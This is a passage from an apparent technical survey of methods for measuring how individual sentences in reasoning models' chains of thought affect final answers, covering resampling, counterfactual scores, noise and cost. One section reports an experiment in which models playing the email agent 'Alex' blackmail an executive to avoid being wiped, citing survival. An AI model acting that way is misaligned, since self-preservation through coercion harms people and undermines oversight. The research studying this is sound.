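Resampling measures a step's total effect by generating rollouts from just before and just after the step and comparing their final answers. It applies self-consistency sampling from a fixed prefix, but measures how the step changes the distribution of answers instead of selecting the most common one.

### From voting to attribution

A partial trace defines a probability distribution over all the ways the model might continue it (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026, *Thought Branches*). *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) extends the sum behind the majority vote to any point in a trace. The probability of an answer at that point is a sum over every possible continuation. We can estimate it from the share of rollouts that end in that answer.

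Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, improved accuracy by resampling from inside a trace. They cut one trace wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" marked a change of direction, had the model continue once from each cut, and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose by up to 13 points on one year's AIME problems and up to 10 points on the next year's. One continuation per cut is enough for a vote, but attribution needs more because it requires a good estimate of the answer probabilities before and after each step.

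*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) estimated these probabilities token by token and looked for sudden shifts. Bogdan and colleagues applied the idea to sentences in the longer traces of reasoning models. These comparisons estimate what a prefix leads to, but *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) objects that they don't measure how much the prefix helps compared with starting again.

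### Three scores for a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues compare the distribution of final answers without a sentence, p, with the distribution with it, q. The score is again the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), summed over final answers instead of tokens. They calculate it from three sets of answers.

| Score | Answers without the sentence (p) | Answers with the sentence (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-answer importance | 100 forced answers from just before it | 100 forced answers from just after it |
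| Resampling importance | 100 rollouts from just before it | 100 rollouts from just after it |
| Counterfactual importance | Only those rollouts from just before it that begin with a sentence of different meaning | 100 rollouts from just after it |

Suppose the answers split evenly between 19 and 20 without a sentence, and 90% of them are 19 with it. The score is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

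A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Exchanging p and q would give 0.37, so scores are comparable only if they use the same direction. The formula also gives infinity if some answer appears without the sentence but never with it, which can easily happen in 100 rollouts. Researchers can prevent this by first adding a small amount to each count. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues avoid both problems by using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each answer. In this example it is 0.4 in either direction, and it never exceeds 1.

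The filter for different meanings is meant to remove rollouts in which the model only rewords the original sentence. A small language model converts the original sentence and its replacement into vectors, and the filter keeps the rollout only if their cosine similarity is below 0.8. This threshold was the median similarity between originals and replacements, so the filter removes about half of all rollouts.

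Return to the invented 66666 example, in which 60 of 100 rollouts reach 19 from just before step 3 and 95 of 100 from just after it. Suppose 40 of the first 100 begin by restating the point about the leading zero, and 38 of those reach 19. Only 22 of the other 60 do so, or 37%. Filtering increases the effect of step 3 from 0.35 to 0.58, and its KL score from 0.56 to 1.26 nats. Du and colleagues prove the general relation for differences in probability:

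filtered effect = unfiltered effect / (1 − π)

Here π is the probability that the model writes the same step again. The formula implies that the unfiltered score underestimates the importance of sentences the model tends to repeat, because the repeats make the two sets of rollouts more alike. Bogdan and colleagues suggest instead that the score may overestimate the importance of these sentences.

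Cosine similarity is only a rough guide to meaning. "The leading 6 is 1110" would probably count as a repeat of "The leading 6 is 0110", although it supports a different answer. The filter can also leave very little data. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning, and calculations are among the sentences that resampling changes least often.

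### Why plans score higher than calculations

The main experiment used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Bogdan and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace, 20 traces in all. GPT-4o labelled every sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating or expressing uncertainty. The researchers excluded sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

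Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance. Among the common sentence types, counterfactual importance was highest for planning and for uncertainty, which includes backtracking ("Wait, is that always the case?"). It was lower for calculations and recalled facts. Repeating the resampling on R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the same problems gave the same pattern.

The two results are compatible. A forced answer can draw only on what the model has worked out so far, so deciding to convert a number to decimal hardly changes that answer, while the calculations that follow do change it. In a rollout, the model has time to carry out the plan, so the plan gets credit for the calculations it leads to. The calculations get little credit of their own, even if the answer requires them, because the model would usually perform them anyway, either in the next sentence or soon afterwards.

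Resampling also shows how plans and calculations affect later sentences. In one of Bogdan and colleagues' problems, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Calculating the difference as 89 added 0.24 to the probability of a remark that this seemed large, and that remark made several later checks more likely. Adding up the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22.

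Ten problems are a small sample, and choosing problems with uncertain outcomes favours sentences that decide between approaches.

### The 66666 problem, measured

In the real trace, the share of rollouts reaching 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model settled on multiplying five digits by four. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model turned to the decimal conversion. That sentence had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answers did not reveal its role, because the model had announced the conversion but not yet started it.

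Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13:

| Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|
| Try converting the number to decimal first | Correct |
| Try converting the number step by step | Correct |
| Convert the first few digits to binary | Wrong |
| Think about the conversion process | Wrong |
| The first digit is 6, which is 0110 in binary | Wrong |

The last replacement contains the fact that explains why the answer is 19, yet that rollout still ended in a wrong answer. Sentence 12 had also mentioned checking for a leading zero. In this trace, having the relevant fact apparently helped less than switching to a method that gives the right answer whether or not the model notices the zero. Five rollouts are only an illustration, but they show why it is hard to guess a sentence's importance from its content.

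The first replacement means nearly the same thing as sentence 13, so the filter would probably discard it. Without the filter, its success would count as evidence that the model did not need sentence 13.

### Self-advantage

Du and colleagues use a score that has a direction as well as a size. Let s be the question and the trace so far, and let a be the next step. The reward r is 1 if a rollout ends in the answer that the original trace gave, and 0 otherwise. Then

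V(s) = E[r | s]

Q(s, a) = E[r | s, a]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

E is the average over rollouts, so V is the probability, before the step, that the model reaches its original answer. Q is that probability after the step, and A is the step's self-advantage. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where an action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average action. In the invented example, step 3's self-advantage is its unfiltered effect of 0.35.

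One trace, on a competition geometry problem, contains two steps that look almost equally useful. In one, the model suspects an error in the problem setup and decides to check it again, which does not change the probability of its final answer. In the other, it suspects that the coordinates of point A are wrong, which leads it to find a sign error and raises the probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models do poorly at identifying the steps that change this probability from the text alone.

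### Noise and false positives

These scores are estimates from a limited number of rollouts. With n rollouts on each side of a step, the standard error of the difference between two probabilities p_1 and p_2 is

SE = √(p_1(1 − p_1)/n + p_2(1 − p_2)/n)

When both probabilities are near 0.5, the standard error of their difference is about 0.07 with 100 rollouts on each side and 0.10 with 50, the number Du and colleagues used. If a step has no effect, chance will still produce a difference of more than 0.14 about 5% of the time with 100 rollouts. The jump from 0.60 to 0.95 is much too large to be chance.

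Noise also inflates KL scores, because they cannot be negative. If two answers are equally likely with or without a sentence, its score should be zero, but it will average about 0.01 nats with 100 rollouts on each side, and about 0.06 if only ten replacements pass the filter.

A trace of 144 sentences requires 144 comparisons. At the 5% level, about seven would appear significant even if no sentence had any effect. Adjacent comparisons also share data, since the rollouts from just after one step are the same as those from just before the next. If one batch of rollouts reaches the original answer unusually often by chance, the step before it will seem to help and the step after it to hurt.

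Du and colleagues simulated traces in which the probability never changed. Testing each step individually for an effect larger than 0.1 still flagged at least one step in 14 to 25% of these traces. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, reduced this to 0.2% or less, but the corrected test detected a real jump of 0.2 less than 5% of the time. For real traces, they randomly split the rollouts into two halves. Only 10 to 36% of the steps that individual tests flagged in one half were flagged again in the other.

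More rollouts would help, but a single comparison needs about 392 on each side to detect a jump of 0.1 reliably. Changepoint detection instead pools rollouts from neighbouring steps. It assumes that the probability of the original answer stays level for a stretch of the trace and then jumps. An algorithm called PELT divides the trace into segments so as to minimize

Σ −[K ln(K/N) + (N − K) ln(1 − K/N)] + λ × (number of boundaries), where the sum runs over the segments

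N is the number of rollouts in a segment, and K is the number that reach the original answer. The first part is small when each segment has a steady success rate, while the penalty λ discourages unnecessary boundaries. Du and colleagues set λ so that at most 2% of flat simulated traces would get any boundary. A segment of 25 steps contains 1,250 rollouts, so its success rate is much more certain than a single step's.

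They then kept a boundary only if the jump was at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and they could locate it at a single step. Of 17,310 boundaries, 7,563 met both conditions. They call the steps at these boundaries consequential. In the split-half test, 97 to 99% of consequential steps passed again.

The method still misses many smaller effects. In simulations it found about half of the jumps of 0.15, three-quarters of those of 0.2 and 96% of those of 0.3. It can also credit a gradual change to a single step, as it did in 81% of simulated traces where the probability climbed evenly over five steps. Du and colleagues estimate that 4 to 13% of real traces contain such climbs, with the highest rate in thinking mode, Qwen3's setting for extended reasoning.

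### Which steps are consequential

Consequential steps were rare in traces by Qwen3-1.7B, making up 1.8% of steps with thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on. Much of the difference arises because thinking mode produces several times as many steps per trace. The published totals work out to roughly 1.3 consequential steps per trace without thinking mode and 0.8 with it, although the thinking traces covered fewer problem sets. Easy problems had fewer consequential steps, as expected when a model's eventual answer is already likely before it starts reasoning.

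The types of step that were most often consequential also depended on the mode and on whether the final answer was correct:

| Thinking mode | Traces with a correct answer | Traces with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Expressing uncertainty, checking | Stating the final answer |
| On | Calculating, expressing uncertainty | Stating the final answer |

Du and colleagues suggest that without thinking mode, the model often invents a wrong answer at the very end instead of building toward it.

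These results match those of Bogdan and colleagues on uncertainty but not on calculation. Part of the disagreement comes from averaging over different problems. In thinking mode, uncertainty ranked first among correct traces on both sets of AIME problems, and calculation ranked first on GSM8K, which is much easier. The units also differ, since a step between two blank lines can contain both a plan and the calculation that carries it out. Du and colleagues also count how often a type of step passes a threshold, while Bogdan and colleagues average the scores of all sentences of that type. The finding that plans matter more than calculations may therefore not apply to other models, problems or ways of dividing the trace.

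### The cost of resampling

Each rollout has to regenerate the rest of the trace. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If the sentences are equally long and each new ending is about as long as the original one, the average rollout has 2,104 tokens, half the length of the trace. With 100 rollouts per sentence, the total is

144 × 100 × 2,104 ≈ 30 million tokens

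This is about 7,200 times the length of the trace, not counting the prefix tokens the model has to process. Resampling all 20 traces would take about 600 million tokens. A trace twice as long, with twice as many sentences, takes four times as many tokens to resample.

Testing every token takes far more computation. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of generated tokens as about NT²/2, for N rollouts at each of T positions. With 100 rollouts per position, a 4,208-token trace would require generating about 885 million tokens. The study used 64 rollouts per token on 1,610 mostly shorter traces, which took 4,047 hours of computation on A100 graphics processors, or about 2.5 hours per trace.

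This resampling let Ko and colleagues find the exact token at which a solution went wrong. In one trace, the model was factorizing 1,092 and wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most rollouts from that point failed. They call a token a cliff if it lowers the probability of the correct answer by more than 0.1 + 1.645 × SE, so the threshold is higher where the estimates are noisier. Some tokens will still pass the threshold by chance, about one in a 500-token trace whose true probability stays at 0.5.

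To check the cliffs, or sharp drops in the probability of a correct answer, new rollouts were sampled from just before and just after the first cliff in each incorrect trace. The original rollouts would exaggerate the effect, because selecting the largest measured drops also selects the largest errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of grade-school problems, 60% of new rollouts from before the cliff were correct, compared with 23% from after it. Testing only every fourth token would cut computation by three-quarters, but it found just 41% of the cliffs, partly because the probability can fall and recover within four tokens.

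In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to estimate the whole curve of answer probabilities with less compute. With up to 1,000 rollouts per token, most of the fluctuations disappeared, leaving long smooth stretches with a few sharp changes. The noise fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rollouts, as sampling theory predicts, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. Their method finds changepoints, then averages the answer counts of neighbouring positions within each segment. With 30 rollouts at every fourth token, this smoothing improved the estimate as much as multiplying the number of rollouts by 3.3.

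Around the largest changes, where the distribution shifted by at least 0.2 in total variation distance, the smoothed estimates were instead slightly worse than the raw ones. Bigelow and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, but this weakness matters for attribution because the largest shifts mark the steps that researchers most want to measure. Smoothed estimates are therefore better suited to finding candidate steps, which researchers can then measure with new rollouts on both sides of each step.

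## Repetition, self-correction and restarts

More rollouts reduce the noise in a resampling score, but they do not correct errors from the design of the comparison. The model may bring a removed idea back later in the trace. It may also respond weakly to a replacement sentence that it would never have written. If rollouts have a token limit, a routine step can look decisive because the remaining work has just become short enough to finish within it.

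### When a removed idea returns

Counterfactual importance discards rollouts that begin by restating the original sentence, but it keeps those that begin differently and restate it, say, ten sentences later. If the restatement affects the answer as the original did, the answers barely change, and the sentence gets a low score even though the answer may depend on it.

Macar and colleagues measure how persistent an idea is with a score they call resilience:

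1. Cut the trace just before the chosen sentence and have the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original, again by cosine similarity.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold (the median similarity), add one to the score, cut the trace before that sentence and sample again.
4. Stop when no new sentence is close enough, or after a set number of rounds.

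Suppose the model replaces step 3 of the 66666 trace with a decimal conversion but mentions the leading zero later, while checking its result. The program cuts the trace at that remark and samples again. If the remark does not come back, step 3 has a resilience of 1.

A second score, counterfactual++ importance, uses only rollouts from which the idea is completely absent:

importance++ = KL(answers when no sentence from position i onward resembles sentence i ‖ answers when sentence i is present)

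### The blackmail experiment

Macar and colleagues applied both scores to a test scenario from Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe, and their traces often include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." The researchers tested whether such sentences lead to the blackmail.

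Macar and colleagues used four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage or making a plan.

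Self-preservation sentences were the least resilient type in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes were about equally likely, a divergence of that size would correspond to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Planning sentences, such as a decision to email Kyle and threaten him, had higher scores. Ordinary counterfactual importance was roughly the same for every sentence type.

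The self-preservation scores are compatible with no effect, because they are below the average of about 0.01 that noise alone can produce with 100 rollouts on each side. Scores this low may also mean that one outcome was nearly certain in many of the comparisons, which would leave little room for any sentence to change the result.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are rationalizations more than causes. They also call the result a null finding and say it is not definitive evidence about whether current models act to preserve themselves. The motive could also come from other text. The prompt already describes the wipe and includes an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its goals, and a plan to stop the wipe implies the same motive. Removing "My primary goal is survival" does not remove that text.

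### Selecting rollouts by what happens later

Counterfactual++ importance can be misleading because, by definition, it keeps only the rollouts without the idea. Whether an idea returns depends on how the rest of the rollout goes, which also affects the answer, so this selection can change the mix of answers even if the idea has no influence.

This objection is inferred from the definition, not from experiments, and the following counts are invented to illustrate it. Suppose 60 rollouts begin with something other than step 3 of the 66666 trace, and half of them reach 19. In both cases below, later mentions of the leading zero do not affect the answer.

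| | Later mentions mostly follow the answer 19 | Later mentions mostly follow the answer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts without step 3 that reach 19 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Rollouts that never mention the zero | 30 | 30 |
| Of those, rollouts that reach 19 | 6 (20%) | 24 (80%) |
| Rollouts with step 3 that reach 19 | 50% | 80% |
| Real effect of step 3 | None | 30 points |
| Effect after filtering | 30 points | None |

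In the first case, the answer depends on whether the model converts the number to decimal. After reaching 19, the model usually explains why the quick method gives 20, so the filter discards 24 of the 30 successes, and step 3 appears to matter when it does not. In the second case, step 3 helps. But when the model reaches 20, it usually rechecks its work, notices the leading zero and dismisses it, so the filter discards most of the failures and the measured effect disappears.

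Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied a related practice, which is to test faithfulness only on problems that the model answered correctly. Their formula for the resulting error applies to any filter:

filtered rate − unfiltered rate = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Let A be 1 if a rollout in the table reaches 19, and let C be 1 if the filter keeps it. In the first case, the covariance of A and C is 6/60 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.15. Dividing this by 0.5, the fraction of rollouts the filter keeps, gives an error of −0.30, which is the fall from 50% to 20%. The filter causes no error if A and C are uncorrelated.

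Pan and Pan measured the size of such an error by giving GLM-5.3 a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems, along with a version of each in which one intermediate value was different. The model solved 50.7% of the altered problems overall, but 58.1% of those whose original version it had also solved. Part of this 7.4-point gap arose because the problems whose original version it had solved tended to be shorter. Three other models had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, two of which could be due to chance. Pan and Pan recommend scoring all traces whenever possible.

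Repeated resampling partly solves the problem with counterfactual++ importance. If the program cuts a rollout at the point where the idea returns and resamples from there, it keeps the earlier text. A rollout that has already reached 19 by decimal conversion would then keep its answer and stay in the sample. Repairing every rollout this way would give the correct effect in both columns of the table. But Macar and colleagues define the score by a condition on whole rollouts, so rollouts that never lose the idea still drop out. Reporting how many drop out would show how much selection remains.

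A test without this filter also supports their result for self-preservation, since inserting self-preservation sentences into traces hardly changed the blackmail rate. The ranking that puts planning first is less certain, because ordinary counterfactual importance did not differ clearly between sentence types.

The effect of a very persistent idea is hard to measure because few rollouts omit it. If a model has an 80% chance of stating an idea at each of three points, fewer than 1% of its rollouts will omit it entirely, and those rollouts may be unusual in other ways. If the model always states the idea, there are no rollouts without it to compare. Mahale (2026) makes the same point about AI agents in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. If an agent takes the same action every time it redraws a step, the measured effect is zero however important the step is. Mahale treats such a zero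 as a missing measurement, so a score should come with the share of redraws that changed the step.

Mahale also recommends reusing the original random numbers for all later steps, so that chance differences in the later text do not obscure a step's effect. In a four-step artificial process, this method gave the two steps with no influence a score of exactly zero. However, the decisive step also scored zero in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancelled out. Reusing random numbers is also less useful for long traces, since the same number can select unrelated tokens once the texts differ.

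### Replacements the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. To compare the two, they inserted sentences that might discourage the model from blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They repeated the test in a scenario where the model might report someone's misconduct.

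The off-policy sentences came from the researchers, other models, and the same model's traces from different contexts. For the on-policy version, the researchers sampled many next sentences from the model at the chosen position and kept those with the intended meaning. They made the insertions at the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each trace.

Off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at random positions.

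Macar and colleagues also classified what happened immediately after each insertion. Each table cell gives the share of insertions that had no effect, then the share that changed the model's plan. After the remaining insertions, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan. The last column comes from a separate test on MATH problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
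|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 24.5%, 64.7% | 14.0%, 78.5% | 9.2%, 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1%, 64.2% | 25.7%, 70.5% | 24.2%, 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6%, 62.0% | 17.8%, 77.8% | 22.5%, 48.6% |
| Resampled at that position | 11.4%, 67.4% | 7.1%, 87.4% | 32.3%, 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the off-policy sentences, compared with 11% of the on-policy ones. But off-policy sentences changed the immediate plan nearly as often as on-policy ones did, so this difference cannot fully explain their weak effect on the outcome. The model may have returned to its earlier plan later in the trace.

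The resampled, on-policy sentences may also have worked better because they followed from what the model had just written, whereas a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. In another test, an AI agent wrote insertions with access to the model's token probabilities. These still had less effect than resampled sentences, so making a sentence probable was evidently not enough to match them.

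In mathematics, by contrast, the model ignored 32% of the resampled sentences and only 9% of the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Resampled sentences still scored slightly higher on a separate 0-to-5 scale of immediate effect, at 3.84 compared with 3.49. Since much of the research on step attribution uses mathematics problems, the blackmail results do not show that handwritten edits generally understate a step's importance.

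### Do models notice foreign text?

In slides for a 2026 conference, Macar and colleagues propose that a model ignores or overwrites off-policy text because the text seems "not me" or "not relevant". Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, give evidence against a simple version of the first explanation. They warned four large open models that someone might have edited their traces, then asked whether anyone had. Accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the edit had removed the second half of the trace. The models were no better at detecting edits to their own traces than to those of other models. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

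Relevance had a clearer effect. When Napa and colleagues told the models that a trace contained one inserted step, the models located an irrelevant step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions. They located a paraphrased or deleted step only a few per cent of the time.

A model can still respond differently to text it did not write, even if it cannot report the difference. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is high when a model spreads probability over many tokens. Five chat models each had lower entropy when reading their own responses than when reading other models' responses to the same questions. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. A model that had not yet been trained for chat did not show this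 difference.

G. and Lindsey traced part of this effect to an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token was. An off-policy sentence might therefore make the continuation less predictable even if the model writes nothing about it. However, their experiments used ordinary chat responses and did not test whether higher entropy makes a model return to its earlier reasoning.

### What this means for tests that insert text

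An inserted mistake may be easier to catch than one the model makes itself. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to recognise and correct errors inserted into multiplication and Sudoku traces. They tested each model on new inserted errors and on natural errors made by a version of the same model trained only on correct traces. In Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of the inserted errors and 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones.

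The inserted multiplication errors included at least 95% of the natural ones, so unfamiliar kinds of error do not explain why the models failed. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned to recognise errors where they naturally occur. The gap may be smaller in models without this special training, but we still cannot assume that a model that corrects an inserted mistake would have corrected its own.

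Other off-policy insertions have large effects. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters state their confidence after each step of a mathematics problem. At the first mistake, their average confidence was still 95% or more. Theron then changed the stated confidence at that step to either 95% or 10%, which was very unlike what the models normally wrote, and had them continue. The lower figure raised the share of traces that recovered by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. When the step was already correct, the lower figure reduced the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points.

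Theron's design includes a useful control. Both versions contain an artificial confidence figure in the same format, so the difference between them comes from the number, not the editing. A test that inserts a mistake could similarly include a harmless edit of the same length and style.

Resampling cannot fully replace handwritten edits, because it produces only sentences that the model is reasonably likely to write. To test whether a model uses the digits 0110 in step 3, a researcher may need to change them to 1110, which the model might not write even once in thousands of samples.

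### Comparing a prefix with a fresh start

Resampling can also mislead when each rollout has a token limit. Suppose a model needs about 3,000 tokens to solve a problem by any route, and each rollout is limited to 1,000. Rollouts that start early in the trace run out of tokens and fail, while those that start after token 2,000 succeed. The step at token 2,000 then seems crucial to the solution, though it may be routine arithmetic.

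*It's the Problem, Not the Path*, by Yigit Utku Bulut (September 2026), introduces a control for this problem. It compares continuing from a prefix with starting again, using the same total number of tokens:

advantage(t) = p(t; B) − R(t + B)

p(t; B) is the share of rollouts that solve the problem when each starts from a prefix of t tokens and can add up to B more. R(t + B) is the share of fresh attempts that solve it with a budget of t + B tokens. In the main experiment, B was 1,024, with up to 512 extra tokens for writing the answer. A prefix of 3,072 tokens would be compared with fresh attempts that have a budget of 4,096 tokens. Bulut ran four fresh attempts at each of four budgets from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens and interpolated R between those budgets.

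The experiment tested two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on the same 89 MATH problems. In an early test, Ministral-3 seemed to have breakthroughs partway through its traces. When Bulut raised the rollout limit to 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems from a prefix of only 16 tokens. The apparent breakthroughs were the points where the rest of the solution fit within the original limit.

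A prefix counted as a real breakthrough only if at least 75% of its rollouts succeeded and its advantage was at least 0.5. Three of the 178 combinations met these conditions, but in two of them fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens also succeeded reliably. That left one case in which the prefix seemed to provide something that a fresh start did not.

The figure of one in 178 makes such cases look rarer than the evidence warrants. Bulut classified 84 of the 178 combinations as unsolved, and in another 43 the model could already solve the problem from the first 16 tokens. Only the other 51 could have shown a later breakthrough. The required advantage was also large, and lowering it to 0.25 raised the number of combinations that met the conditions from three to seven.

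Prefixes were still useful. Bulut examined 13 Ministral-3 traces in which rollouts became reliably successful only at the last point tested. In nine of them, the fresh attempts covered the budgets needed for a matched comparison, and continuing from the prefix beat starting again every time, with a median advantage of 0.31. In the other four, the nearest available budget was slightly too small, and continuing from the prefix did better in two and tied in two. These traces were included because their prefixes had led to success, which favours the prefix, and each fresh success rate is based on only four attempts per budget.

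With 8,192 tokens, fresh attempts reached the 75% threshold in 11 of the 13 cases and matched the prefix's own success rate in nine. Most of these prefixes had therefore saved tokens but had not enabled a solution that was otherwise out of reach. In the other two cases, a larger budget might have been enough.

The two models failed for different reasons. Among the newer problems that it could not solve almost immediately, Ministral-3 solved 0% from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4's share stayed between 10% and 12%. A useful prefix may save Ministral-3 a long computation, while Gemma-4 seems to lack something that more tokens do not provide. Bulut tested only compressed versions of these small models on one kind of problem, so breakthroughs may be more common in larger reasoning models.

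The control measures the value of a whole prefix, but it could be extended to a single step. Suppose rollouts from just before a step do as well as fresh attempts with 3,000 tokens, and rollouts from just after it do as well as fresh attempts with 5,000. The step is then worth about 2,000 tokens. If fresh attempts can't match the rollouts from after the step at any budget, the step may have made success possible.

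This distinction also affects how to read the sentence scores in *Thought Anchors*. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved some of the time, so it could reach the correct answer to each one from scratch. In the 66666 trace, the sentence that switched to decimal conversion made 19 much more likely in that attempt, but other attempts could reach 19 without it.

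## Finding where in the trace the answer is settled

Researchers can plot the probability of the final answer after each step of a trace. The curve shows roughly where the answer becomes settled. Forced answers and rollouts produce different curves, and researchers can easily draw a conclusion from one that only the other could support.

### Two curves for one trace

A forced-answer curve shows how probable the full trace's answer is as a forced answer after each step. A rollout curve shows the share of rollouts from each point that end in the same answer. For the short 66666 trace, the curves might look like this. (These numbers are invented.)

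| Text so far | Most likely forced answer | Probability of 19 as a forced answer | Share of rollouts reaching 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 20 (0.60) | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Step 1 | 20 (0.70) | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 20 (0.95) | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 19 (0.70) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Steps 1 to 4 | 19 (0.80) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Steps 1 to 5 | 19 (0.97) | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The forced-answer curve shows whether the model can answer 19 from the text so far, while the rollout curve shows how likely it is to reach 19 if it keeps reasoning. Given only the question, the model would usually answer 20 if forced to answer immediately, yet 65% of its full traces reach 19.

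A flat stretch means the steps in it did not change the probability, though later steps may still depend on them. A gradual climb suggests that several steps contributed, and a jump suggests that one step did. On a rollout curve, a jump often marks a choice of method, as at sentence 13 of the real 66666 trace that Bogdan and colleagues analysed. On a forced-answer curve, it usually marks where a decisive result appears in the text.

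### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues used forced-answer curves in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* to find the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on mathematics, logic and science problems. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut the trace after sentence i, mark the reasoning as finished and add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
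2. Convert the network's scores for the next token (the answer logits) into probabilities, and record the confidence p_i in the first token of the answer.
3. Let the model finish the answer by greedy decoding, and check whether it is equivalent to the final answer.
4. Repeat this for every sentence and find the largest one-sentence gain in confidence:

i* = arg max over i of (p_i − p_(i−1))

Sentence i* is the commitment boundary. A threshold halfway between the confidence without a trace and the confidence with the full trace also divides the sentences into stages. The model has no guess when confidence is below the threshold, and either a temporary guess or its final one when confidence is above it.

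In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, most confidence values were close to either the starting level or the final level. Across 3,119 traces, the median ratio of the largest gain in confidence to the second largest was 4.6. Scalena and colleagues conclude that a single sentence usually takes the model to its final answer. The shortage of intermediate values is better evidence for this than the ratio, which alone would not prove it. A trace with one gain of 0.23 and eleven gains of 0.05 would also have a ratio of 4.6, but its largest gain would account for less than a third of the total rise.

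The boundary also depends on how p_i is defined. The main formula uses the probability of the most likely token, whichever answer that token begins. In the table above, that would put the boundary at step 2, where the model's confidence in the wrong answer, 20, rises from 0.70 to 0.95. An appendix defines p_i as the probability of the final answer's first token, which puts the boundary at step 3. In the AIME traces that Scalena and colleagues corrupted, cutting at the boundary always reproduced the final answer, so the boundary never fell where the model favored a different one.

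Their results apply only to problems where reasoning helped. They dropped traces if the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or if the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped traces in which two different answers began with the same token, as 49 and 420 can. This removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of Gemma's traces on AIME.

The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the type of problem. Gemma typically reached it after 13 to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. Traces with a temporary guess were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. The models often kept questioning and rechecking their work after the boundary. Sentences beginning with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after it as before, so readers can't use them to tell whether the answer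 is settled.

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Their main evidence is the test that corrupts numbers before or after the boundary. With half the numbers corrupted, the answer stayed the same in 27% of runs when the corruption came before the boundary and in 72% when it came after.

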